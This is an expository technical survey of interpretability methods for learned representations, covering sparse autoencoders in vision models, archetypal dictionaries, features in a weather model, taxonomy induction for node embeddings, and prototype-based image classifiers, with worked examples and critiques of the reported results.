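*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a score for whether a feature in CLIP has a single meaning. The score is the average DINOv2 similarity between pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures activate the feature strongly. Suppose two pictures of parrots activate a feature at 1 and 0.8, and a picture of a ruler activates it at 0.1. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the ruler picture, the score is about 0.77, because the parrot pair has most of the weight.

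In a test of the score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one thing. Their answers matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

In each of the five places in CLIP that the researchers tested, the best original coordinate scored 0.01. With a BatchTopK autoencoder (a variant of TopK) that had only as many features as the vector has coordinates, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, so sparsity helps even without a larger dictionary. With 64 times as many features, the best one scored 1.00.

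These figures are for the best feature in each dictionary, so they don't measure what share of the features have a single meaning. A perfect score might come from a feature that responds to a few nearly identical pictures. The comparison also puts the original coordinates at a disadvantage, because the score rescales every coordinate to run from 0 to 1. If a coordinate takes both positive and negative values, an average picture then gets a weight of perhaps one half, so unrelated pictures count heavily.

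Changing a feature can also change what a larger system does. LLaVA is a language model that answers questions about pictures, which CLIP encodes for it. The researchers fixed one feature at a chosen value for every patch of the picture, decoded the result and passed it to the language model. They could make LLaVA's answers include the feature's concept or leave it out without changing the language model itself.

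### Archetypal SAE: dictionary vectors made from data

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors can learn quite different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training each method four times with different random seeds, matching the dictionary vectors of two runs one to one as closely as possible, and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. This average can't establish the paper's interpretation that about half the concepts survive from one run to the next, because all the pairs might be moderately similar.

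Their remedy draws on archetypal analysis, a method from 1994 that describes data as mixtures of extreme cases, which are themselves mixtures of data points. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a dictionary vector can point anywhere, including where no real picture lies. The new method instead computes the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is a dictionary vector. The rows of C are 32,000 reference points, each the average of a cluster of real vectors. Each row of W has non-negative entries that add up to one, so the rows of WC are mixtures of these points. With photographs A = (4, 0) and B = (2, 2) as the reference points, a dictionary vector could be ½A + ½B = (3, 1), or any other point on the line between them, but not (0, 5). Λ allows a small deviation of limited size from these mixtures. The researchers need this deviation because the averages do not include the most extreme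 pictures, and mixtures cannot go beyond the points they mix. Training adjusts W and Λ and leaves C fixed.

This combines a basis of concepts with a basis of examples. Each dictionary vector stands for a concept, as in SpLiCE, but is also a mixture of groups of examples, so one can trace it back to actual pictures. SimplEx, discussed later, uses no dictionary and mixes stored examples directly.

The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 vectors for DINOv2. Convex-NMF is an older factorisation that also builds its basis vectors from data points. The last column gives each dictionary's coherence, the highest similarity between any two of its vectors.

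| Method | Variation reproduced | Agreement between runs | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The archetypal version reproduces the vectors about as well as TopK and is far more stable, but some of that stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so runs with the same reference points in the same order start with the same dictionary. The dictionary's high coherence is also a drawback, because nearly parallel vectors can make the coefficients unreliable, as in the POLAR example.

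Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with one vector per object in the set. They then measured how accurately the best single feature for each object predicted whether it was present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 81% and the relaxed archetypal version 94%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so TopK, the ordinary autoencoder, had learned much less than its 81% accuracy suggests.

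Another test measured the similarity between each class's weight vector in a classifier and the closest dictionary vector. For ConvNeXt and a dictionary of 32,000 vectors, the average similarity was 0.17 with TopK and 0.56 with the relaxed archetypal version. We shouldn't expect a similarity of 1 even from a perfect dictionary, because a class's weights are a decoding direction, while a dictionary vector is an encoding direction.

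They found features in DINOv2 that few people would have thought to put on a list of concepts, such as one for the shadows of dogs and one that responds to barbers but not to their customers.

### Cyclones in the node vectors of a weather model

Sparse autoencoders can also explain the nodes of a graph. GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, is a graph neural network whose 40,962 nodes cover the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather data and collected 2.39 billion node vectors from the eighth of its 16 layers. They trained TopK autoencoders on these vectors, including one with 4,096 features, at most 32 of which are active at a node.

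They then checked the features against maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier to predict from that feature alone whether a node lay in a cyclone. The best feature, which is a direction in the representation space, reached an F1 score of 0.48, while the best original coordinate reached 0.01. Since only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, 0.48 is a strong result for a single feature. The feature also followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida, as they moved.

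Other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. Many things near the poles change with the seasons, so these features might track one of those instead.

The most useful control was an untrained copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, so such a rhythm alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. But most of the untrained model's strongest features marked regions of the globe, while the trained model's features corresponded much more closely to weather. Some of the trained model's features, however, followed the layout of its grid and had little to do with the weather.

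The researchers also changed the cyclone feature during a forecast. They multiplied its coefficient by a chosen factor and added back the autoencoder's residual so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. The storms grew stronger or weaker with the feature, and the changes remained physically consistent. This is much better evidence for the name "cyclone" than the match with the maps, because a feature that only detected spinning air might match them too.

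### Names that come after the fact

Most features have no labelled maps to check them against, so people usually name a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most, as in the experiment on directions by Szegedy and colleagues. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a name describes a set of examples, not a direction, and that the set may fit no human word. We call a feature polysemantic if it responds to both tigers and cars, but that judgement depends on our vocabulary.

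They also worked out which sets a feature can pick out in the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder, where each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose kittens, cats and tigers lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. One feature can separate the tigers from the rest. Picking out the cats takes two features, one active above −½ and another active below ½, since only cats activate both. However large the dictionary, no combination of features that must all be active can pick out kittens and tigers without the cats, because the region where they are all active includes everything between any two points in it.

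A feature found in DINOv2 shows how a name can be wrong. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an archetypal autoencoder with 32,000 features on the model's 768-coordinate patch vectors. It used eight features per patch and reproduced more than 88% of the variation. For classes such as "rabbit", one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. Someone who looked only at the active patches would probably call it "grass" or "background". Only masking the rabbit revealed that the feature depended on it, because the feature then disappeared from the rest of the picture. The researchers call such features "Elsewhere" concepts, since they are active when the object is in the picture but not in the patch.

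### Concepts that fill curves and regions

A more basic objection is that some concepts may not be single directions. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the language model Llama 3.1-8B arranges them in a ring, and that colours, temperatures and years also lie on smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved a vector from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

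Suppose a concept fills a circle in a plane. A sparse autoencoder can cover it with four features that point north, east, south and west. Any point on the circle is then a non-negative sum of two neighbouring features. The point 30 degrees north of east, for example, is 0.87×east + 0.5×north. Another run might learn northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest instead. Even when the features of the two dictionaries are paired as closely as possible, their average similarity is only 0.71, although both dictionaries describe the circle perfectly. Part of the instability of sparse autoencoders may therefore be harmless, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue. Constraining the dictionary until every run gives the same features, as the archetypal version does, might just fix one of many equally good choices.

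The researchers tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama and found that none could describe a whole curve with a small fixed group of features, which would be the best case. To reconstruct a curve well, the autoencoders needed many more features than the curve's space has dimensions. When the concept was the year, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Each feature covers only part of the concept, so someone who reads the features one at a time may never notice that they belong together.

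Grouping features by the similarity of their dictionary vectors did not solve the problem. A better method was to look at which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still regard this method as a workaround. All of these tests used a language model, so it is unclear how much of this holds for vision models.

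DINOv2 does show some related signs. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that its dictionary vectors were further from perpendicular than random vectors. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three features, which encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, were active across the whole dataset and so were not sparse. However, the lack of perpendicularity may partly reflect the method, because the archetypal constraint tends to produce similar dictionary vectors, as the coherence of 0.97 in the earlier comparison shows.

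They propose that a patch's vector is a sum of several mixtures. A patch might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures:

x = (mixture of animals) + (mixture of colours) + (mixture of textures)

Within each group, the coefficients are non-negative and add up to one. A concept is then a region around a reference point, and its strength has a natural limit, unlike in the linear view, where one can always add more "rabbit". Moving a vector closer to the rabbit point strengthens the concept, but moving past it gives a vector that no real image produces.

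Their main theoretical argument comes from attention, the operation DINOv2 uses to combine information from different patches. An attention layer has parallel units called heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs, so its output is a sum of mixtures. But the vectors in those mixtures depend on the picture, whereas the proposal requires the same reference points for all pictures. Fel, Wang and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as compatible with the idea but not proof of it, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

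## Taxonomy induction: communities as the concepts of a node embedding

*On Interpretation of Network Embedding via Taxonomy Induction* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) takes its concepts from the node embedding itself, treating each cluster of nearby vectors as a concept. To explain an image classifier, one can collect photographs of striped things, and CLIP has a vector for any word, but a blogger's vector has no caption, and a method like Deepwalk doesn't sort bloggers into named classes. The paper arranges the clusters in a taxonomy, in which broad groups divide into narrower ones. A second stage describes each cluster by attributes of its nodes, such as the topics of bloggers' posts. The method is post hoc, so it works on finished vectors from any embedding method.

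### From vectors to a tree of clusters

The first stage turns the vectors back into a graph. The link between nodes i and j has the weight

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, two nodes at a distance of 1 get a weight of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 get 0.01. To save memory, the method keeps a link only if one node is among the other's nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is a small constant times log₂ of the number of nodes, rounded up, which gives 13 for a network of 5,196 nodes if the constant is 1. This graph differs from the original network because it joins nodes that are close together in the embedding, even if the original network has no link between them.

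The method then factorises A in nearly the same way as Polysemous Deepwalk factorises the network's own links. It looks for a matrix W without negative entries that minimises

‖A − WWᵀ‖²

W has a row for each node and a column for each cluster, and a large entry means the node belongs strongly to the cluster. Suppose the rows for nodes P, Q and R are (0.9, 0), (0.7, 0.5) and (0, 0.9). The inner products are 0.63 for P and Q, 0.45 for Q and R, and 0 for P and R. This fits an embedding where P and R are far apart and Q lies between them.

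W appears twice in the product, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. Liu and colleagues replace the second copy with a new matrix, H, and minimise ‖A − WHᵀ‖² + α‖W − H‖². They solve for one matrix at a time and gradually raise α until the two match.

The right number of clusters is unknown, so the method starts with all the nodes in one cluster and repeatedly splits a cluster in two. For each candidate, it factorises the cluster's part of A with two columns and puts every node in the half where its weight is larger. It then scores the split by the normalised cut:

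s = Σₖ (weight of links from half k to all other nodes) / (weight of all links of half k)

Suppose the links of each half of a cluster have a total weight of 20, of which 2 leads out of the half. The cluster's score is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the halves of another cluster had the same total weights, but 6 and 8 led out of them, its score would be 6/20 + 8/20 = 0.7. The method splits the cluster with the lowest score because its halves are the best separated.

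A few stray nodes can spoil this procedure by splitting off as a cluster of their own. If one part is tiny and its own score is poor, the method sets it aside and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, it leaves the cluster whole. Users can cut the resulting tree at seven clusters or at twenty without starting over.

### Affiliations that do not rebuild the vector

In their 2020 review, Liu and colleagues describe each coefficient in z = Σ pₖbₖ as the degree of affiliation between an instance and a basis vector. The entries of W fit that description, and the centre of each cluster could serve as its basis vector.

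But the factorisation in taxonomy induction rebuilds A, which contains only similarities between nodes. It never adds up the weighted centres or compares the sum with the node's vector. The similarities depend only on distances between vectors, so rotating or shifting all the vectors together changes neither A nor W. The clusters therefore don't depend on Deepwalk's arbitrary coordinates, but for the same reason nobody can recover a node's vector from its affiliations.

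Each split also loses some information. A node with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 goes entirely to the first half, just like a node with weights of 0.9 and 0. If a cluster's centre is (3, 1), members on opposite sides of it, at (3, 2) and (3, 0), get the same description. Further splits may separate them, but the method does not report a residual to show how much the description leaves out.

### Attributes that describe a cluster

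The second stage finds out which attributes distinguish each cluster. It relies on homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link to one another, so it can describe an embedding that used only the links. For a pair of nodes i and j, it computes

σ(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Aᵢⱼ Σₘ Uₘₜ xᵢₘ xⱼₘ))

Here xᵢₘ is the amount of attribute m in node i, and Uₘₜ is the importance of that attribute to cluster t. Training adjusts U to make this value high for pairs within the cluster and low for pairs from other clusters.

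Suppose a topic about hockey makes up 0.6 of one document and 0.5 of another, and the link between them has weight 0.8. If this topic has importance 10 and all other topics have importance zero, the value is 1/(1 + e^−2.4) ≈ 0.92. If this topic's importance were also zero, the value would be 0.5. Pairs with no link in the nearest-neighbour graph always get 0.5, so only pairs that are close in the embedding affect the importances.

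A cluster should share attributes with the larger cluster it came from. Liu and colleagues encourage this with a penalty called the tree-guided group lasso. For each attribute and each cluster in the tree, they take the square root of the sum of its squared importances in that cluster and all clusters below it. The penalty is a weighted sum of these roots.

Suppose cluster 1 splits into 2 and 3, cluster 2 into 4 and 5, and cluster 3 into 6 and 7. If an attribute has an importance of 1 in two clusters and 0 elsewhere, and all the roots have equal weight, the penalties are:

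| Clusters that use the attribute | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Parent and child (2 and 4) | 2√2 + 1 ≈ 3.83 |
| Siblings (4 and 5) | 2√2 + 2 ≈ 4.83 |
| Different branches (4 and 6) | √2 + 4 ≈ 5.41 |

The method therefore favors attributes that continue from parent to child along a branch. It can also take its contrasting pairs only from other branches, so that a cluster isn't penalized for sharing an attribute with its parent.

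### Classes, altered attributes and links

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the versions of BlogCatalog and Flickr later used for Polysemous Deepwalk, and on 20NewsGroups (18,774 news posts, linked if their texts are similar). They first condensed the text into 50 or 60 topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together, and used these topics as the attributes.

For the first stage, they measured how well the clusters matched known classes. The method did about as well as a flat factorisation into the same number of clusters, and better when that number was small. It was also more stable than a similar hierarchy based on k-means, which groups vectors around cluster centres. But on BlogCatalog and Flickr, one of the two embedding methods, LANE, used the class labels in training, so the agreement is evidence that the clusters reflect what is in the embedding, but not that embeddings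 form such classes without labels.

To test the second stage, they copied 3% of the nodes and altered each copy's four most positive and four most negative attributes for its cluster. They then computed the embedding again and compared the copy's neighbours with the original's. If the method had found the attributes that matter, the copy should have moved far away. They define the movement as

shift = |N(z) ∩ N(z′)| / |N(z)|

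where N(z) and N(z′) are the sets of neighbours before and after the change. As printed, this is the share of neighbours that the node keeps, but the text reads a larger shift as more movement. The plotted values rise with the size of the alteration, so they probably show the share of neighbours lost. On that reading, altering the attributes chosen by taxonomy induction moved nodes further than altering those chosen by any of the three rival methods. Read literally, the formula would reverse the ranking.

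Vectors can also move without any change to the attributes. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained five embedding methods 30 times per setting on seven networks, including the same version of BlogCatalog. Two runs rarely gave a node nearly the same list of nearest neighbours, even with node2vec, whose embeddings often matched almost exactly after a rotation. The study did not include LANE or LCMF, the two methods in the shift test, and Liu and colleagues reduced the problem for LCMF by holding its other matrices fixed. Random movement would affect all the rivals equally, so it is unlikely to explain the ranking. But a comparison with copies whose attributes were unaltered would have shown how much of the shift was due to the attributes.

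The same instability could change the taxonomy, which starts from short lists of neighbours. But Schumacher and colleagues also found that, for all methods except GraphSAGE, a node's similarities to these neighbours changed little between runs. This suggests that a neighbour that drops off the list is still nearly as close as before. Large clusters may therefore survive retraining, while small clusters and nodes near a boundary are more likely to change.

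In the third test, the researchers predicted links between news posts from the posts' topics, weighting each topic by its importance to the cluster. Taxonomy induction was generally more precise than two other ways of choosing attributes. This test is the weakest because the links and the topics came from the same texts, so topics could predict many of the links without any embedding. The comparison therefore needed a baseline that weighted all topics equally.

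### Four newsgroups in one cluster

For an example of a taxonomy, Liu and colleagues used vectors of the news posts from LINE, an embedding method that received only the links. When they cut the tree at seven clusters, the keywords for one large cluster included "god", "jesus", "government", "gun", "game" and "team". At twenty clusters, it had become four:

| Newsgroup of most posts | Some leading keywords |
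|---|---|
| Hockey | game, team, player, names of cities and universities |
| Baseball | university, game, team, medical, division |
| Christianity | god, jesus, children, christian, bible |
| General politics | government, state, gun, people, rights |

The split is a success for the first stage, since LINE had no access to the newsgroups' names. Each of the four clusters also inherited some keywords from its parent, which shows the effect of the penalty.

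The keywords are less convincing as names. The labels in the left column come from the dataset's creators, and a reader who saw only "university, game, team, medical, division" would be unlikely to guess baseball. The keywords are even less helpful for telling two other clusters apart. The cluster of mostly Middle East posts has "guns" among its keywords, and the cluster of mostly gun posts has "israeli".

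### Concepts from a knowledge base

If the nodes have names, people can look up what each node is. *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases* (Idahl, Khosla and Anand, 2019) embeds the network of links between Wikipedia pages with Deepwalk and LINE. It takes its concepts from YAGO, a knowledge base that sorts the subjects of these pages into a hierarchy of classes. YAGO classifies Albert Einstein, for example, as a theoretical physicist, a physicist and a scientist.

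Their simpler method averages the vectors of a concept's known members and measures the distance from this centre to the node in question, which they leave out of the average. A smaller distance means that the concept fits better. Their second method first learns a linear map for each concept, which projects the vectors into a space where members lie close together. Training uses triplets made up of two members, a and p, and a non-member n, and minimises

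max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

where d is the distance after projection. The margin m depends on how far apart the concepts are in the hierarchy. For "theoretical physicist", it is 1 if n is another kind of physicist and 2 if n is some other scientist. If a is at a distance of 1 from p and 2.5 from a computer scientist, the loss is 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, so training continues to push the computer scientist away.

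For Einstein, the simple distances ranked the concepts correctly, but they differed only slightly between concepts that applied and concepts that didn't. With Deepwalk, the learned spaces made this difference much larger. For Donald Trump, the best match in one ranking was "leaders of organizations", which applies to him although YAGO did not list him under it. The validation error was lower for narrow concepts such as "theoretical physicist" than for broad ones such as "person", perhaps because broad concepts do not fit into a linear subspace.

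This approach gives every concept a name and lets a node belong to several concepts. Barack Obama can be close to both presidents and Nobel Prize winners, whereas each split in a taxonomy puts a node on one side. But the scores are distances, not coefficients, and each learned map may scale them differently, so scores from different concept spaces may not be comparable. Idahl and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal and say they need a quantitative test with many more concepts.

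### Embeddings with a known meaning

Lin and colleagues test interpretation methods directly, on embeddings whose meaning is known in advance. They build each embedding from one relation between nodes, such as having a link, being a few steps apart or having neighbours with similar labels. For each relation r, a matrix Sᵣ gives the similarity of every pair of nodes. They decompose it as Sᵣ = UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are eigenvectors and Σ holds the eigenvalues, and use the rows of UΣ^½ as node vectors. They then check whether an interpretation method ranks r first among all the relations.

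An ideal embedding has a property they call relation coherence, meaning that if u is more similar to v than to w under the relation, then u is also closer to v in the embedding. Their construction guarantees this only if every node has the same similarity to itself. Suppose u has a similarity of 0.6 to v and 0.5 to w, and the similarities of u, v and w to themselves are 1, 1 and 0.5. The squared distance from u to v is 1 + 1 − 2×0.6 = 0.8, but to w it is only 1 + 0.5 − 2×0.5 = 0.5. In some of the test's relations, nodes have unequal similarities to themselves, so the known answer isn't always perfect.

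The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct relation, so ranks of 2, 1 and 2 give (½ + 1 + ½)/3 ≈ 0.67.

| Network | Property classification | Rank correlation | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CiteSeer | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Brazilian airports | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| US airports | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Photo products | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Computer products | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

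Property classification, a common method, tests how well a classifier can predict a property from the vectors. Random guessing would score about 0.37 with seven relations and 0.46 with the five available for the airports, so the method did no better than chance on Cora and the Brazilian airports. A classifier can often predict a property that is only correlated with whatever shaped the embedding.

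Rank correlation compares similarities with distances over all pairs, which makes it sensitive to tiny differences in distance. Lin and colleagues' method, NCI, ignores most of these differences. It averages two rates: how often a similar node is closer than a dissimilar one by a clear margin, and how often several similar nodes appear in the right order. They report that NCI reduces the error of rank correlation by 39% on average. The computer products, where the error fell to zero, raise that average considerably. For the US airports, the error fell by 10%.

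They also used NCI to examine five ordinary embedding methods. On Cora and CiteSeer, none of them did better than chance at capturing how many links a node's neighbours have. Node2vec represented links and distances well in networks where similar nodes tend to be connected, while graph neural networks were better at representing labels and attributes.

Taxonomy induction describes clusters by attributes alone, so it would produce a list of topics even if the embedding mainly reflected distances in the network. To explain a single node's vector, *TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) takes the nodes with the most and the least similar vectors and fits a linear model that predicts the similarity from closeness in the network and structural features, such as the number of links, as well as attributes. For node2vec, closeness was highly important. A taxonomy of node2vec vectors may therefore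 show where nodes are in the network more reliably than what they have in common.

### Names written by language models

Language models can turn lists of keywords into readable names. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, tested whether such names are also more accurate. They clustered 15,000 papers in each of four fields and gave ChatGPT each cluster's twelve most distinctive terms, along with its main journals and most-cited titles. Annotators then saw the journals and titles and chose the cluster's label from four options.

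| Field | Correct with keywords | Correct with generated names |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Cancer research | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

The generated names were easier to read than the keywords but less accurate in three of the four fields. Part of the keywords' advantage came from matching words in the label with words in the titles, which requires no understanding of the topic. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and two of them agreed on only 76% of the clusters that both labelled.

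A language model that names one cluster at a time may give two clusters the same name, or choose a name so vague that it fits several. Murray and colleagues therefore check for both problems and ask for a new name if they find either. A similar check might have caught the overlapping keywords for guns and the Middle East.

Communities with the same name can also contain different papers. In *Learning Multi-Order Block Structure in Higher-Order Networks*, Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) grouped computer science papers that other papers cite together, and had a language model name the groups from representative papers. Two versions of their method each found a community named for natural language processing and information retrieval. Both communities contained the same 115 core papers, but one also had 44 others, including 20 on distributed systems, and the other had 29 others, including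 10 on computer security.

These names depend on text about the nodes. *HERCULES* (2025) describes a method that clusters texts, images or lists of numbers and has a language model write a title for each cluster. For numbers, users can give the model the variables' names and units. The coordinates of a node embedding have neither, so the vectors alone would give the model little information for writing a title.

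In some recent methods, the language model also helps decide which clusters exist. *Learning Hierarchical Knowledge in Text-Rich Networks with Taxonomy-Informed Representation Learning* (2026) starts with small clusters and uses a language model to decide whether to split those whose vectors are too dissimilar. The model also writes labels and summaries and reassigns outliers. The method then merges the clusters into larger ones. *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) divides concepts from the top down and stops dividing a concept if the language model judges that no split is needed.

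Such trees are probably easier to read than the one for the newsgroups, but they partly reflect how the language model tends to categorize things. In taxonomy induction, the splits depend only on the vectors, so a strange cluster is evidence about the embedding. A language model might remove that cluster. In *Interpretable Unsupervised Community Detection with LLM-Symbolized Structured Processes*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the rules for merging communities and cleaning up their boundaries. People can read these rules to see why a node ended up in its community, which they can't learn from keywords or a name.

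## ProtoPNet: image patches as prototypes

A list of keywords can describe a cluster poorly, as the newsgroup taxonomy showed. Example-wise interpretation shows a typical member instead. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) explains each cluster by one real member, the prototype, and the few features that matter for the cluster. For a cluster of chili dishes, the prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and the important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato. The model treats every other item as a mixture of the important parts of several prototypes. In a test, 24 people assigned recipes, shown as lists of ingredients, to one of four to six clusters. They were right 85.9% of the time when each cluster came with its prototype's ingredients, and 71.3% when it came with an equally long list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. The prototypes' important ingredients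 were not marked, so the ingredients of a real recipe were enough to produce the gain.

### Matching patches to prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs. They tested it mainly on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Training requires a species label for each bird, but no labels for parts such as heads or wings.

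ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, such as VGG or ResNet. These layers turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell in the grid corresponds to a patch of the photograph and holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

For each prototype p, the model computes the squared distance to every patch vector z and converts it into a similarity:

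s = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at distance zero, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The model keeps the highest of the 49 similarities as a measure of how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the photograph.

### Three stages of training

The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It minimises

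classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own species, averaged over the training images. The separation loss, Sep, is minus the same average for the prototypes of all other species. Suppose an image's closest prototype of the right species is at a squared distance of 0.2 and its closest prototype of a wrong species is at 0.5. The image's term is then 0.2 in Clst and −0.5 in Sep, and training lowers the total by pulling the first prototype closer and pushing the second away.

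Neither loss prevents two prototypes of the same species from representing the same body part. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay all showed wings.

The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its species, so the model can show a user the real patch that each prototype comes from. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species' score is far enough ahead. Their bound on the change in each species' score is m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ lies between 0 and 1. For ten prototypes this is never below 6.9, so the guarantee covers only predictions with a lead of at least about 14 points.

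The third stage fits the final linear layer, which adds up the weighted similarities to give each species a score. Until then, a prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The third stage pushes the weights for other species towards zero by penalising their size. The model therefore relies less on negative reasoning, such as "this is a sparrow because it lacks a woodpecker's head".

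### Classifying a woodpecker

Suppose a small model has two prototypes for the red-bellied woodpecker and one for the downy woodpecker. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker gives these (invented) values:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for red-bellied | Weight for downy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 0.10 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
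| Downy, wing | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

The red-bellied woodpecker scores 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0 and the downy woodpecker 3.0, which gives the red-bellied a probability of 98%. The explanation consists of the three prototypes, the patches that matched them and these numbers. It shows that the wing matched the wrong species slightly better, and that the red-bellied scored higher because of the head.

The table compares the accuracy of ProtoPNet on CUB-200 with that of ordinary classifiers that use the same convolutional layers.

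| Convolutional layers | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet was better with the two weakest sets of layers and up to 3.5 points worse with the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left a reader with thirty prototypes per species to look at. These results also depend on hand-drawn boxes around the birds, which Chen and colleagues used to crop the photographs. On full photographs, three individual ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7%.

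### Similarities instead of a sum

ProtoPNet's basis vectors are real examples, but it does not represent a patch as a weighted sum of them. If the prototypes are the photographs A = (4, 0) and B = (2, 2) from the first section, the vectors (4, 2) and (2, 0) both lie at a squared distance of 4 from each prototype, so all four similarities are 0.22. Because the two vectors have the same similarities, no rule, including the sum 0.22×A + 0.22×B, can recover both vectors from them.

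With 2,000 prototypes, one could usually work out a patch's vector from its distances to all of them, much as a phone finds its position from its distances to satellites. But the model keeps only the best match for each prototype, and the best matches for a head and a wing come from different patches. The final list of similarities therefore describes the whole photograph and not any one vector. (SimplEx, discussed next, does mix stored examples to rebuild a vector.)

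TesNet, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, comes closer to a sum. It gives each species ten basis vectors of length one and trains them to be at right angles by penalising

‖BBᵀ − I‖²

The rows of B are the species' basis vectors, and I is the identity matrix. BBᵀ contains all the inner products of these vectors, so the penalty is zero only if every vector has length one and is perpendicular to the others. TesNet also replaces ProtoPNet's distances with inner products, which equal the coefficients when the vectors meet these conditions.

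Suppose a species has the basis vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and a patch has the vector (1, 3, 2). The inner products are 3 and 1, and

(1, 3, 2) = 3×(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1×(−0.8, 0.6, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

The last term is the residual. Training pushes one patch in each image to point in nearly the same direction as one of the basis vectors for the image's species, which keeps that patch's residual small relative to the length of its vector. Other patches may still have large residuals, because ten vectors cannot span a space of 64 or 128 dimensions. TesNet also keeps only the highest inner product over all patches for each basis vector, so its scores for a head and a wing again come from different patch vectors.

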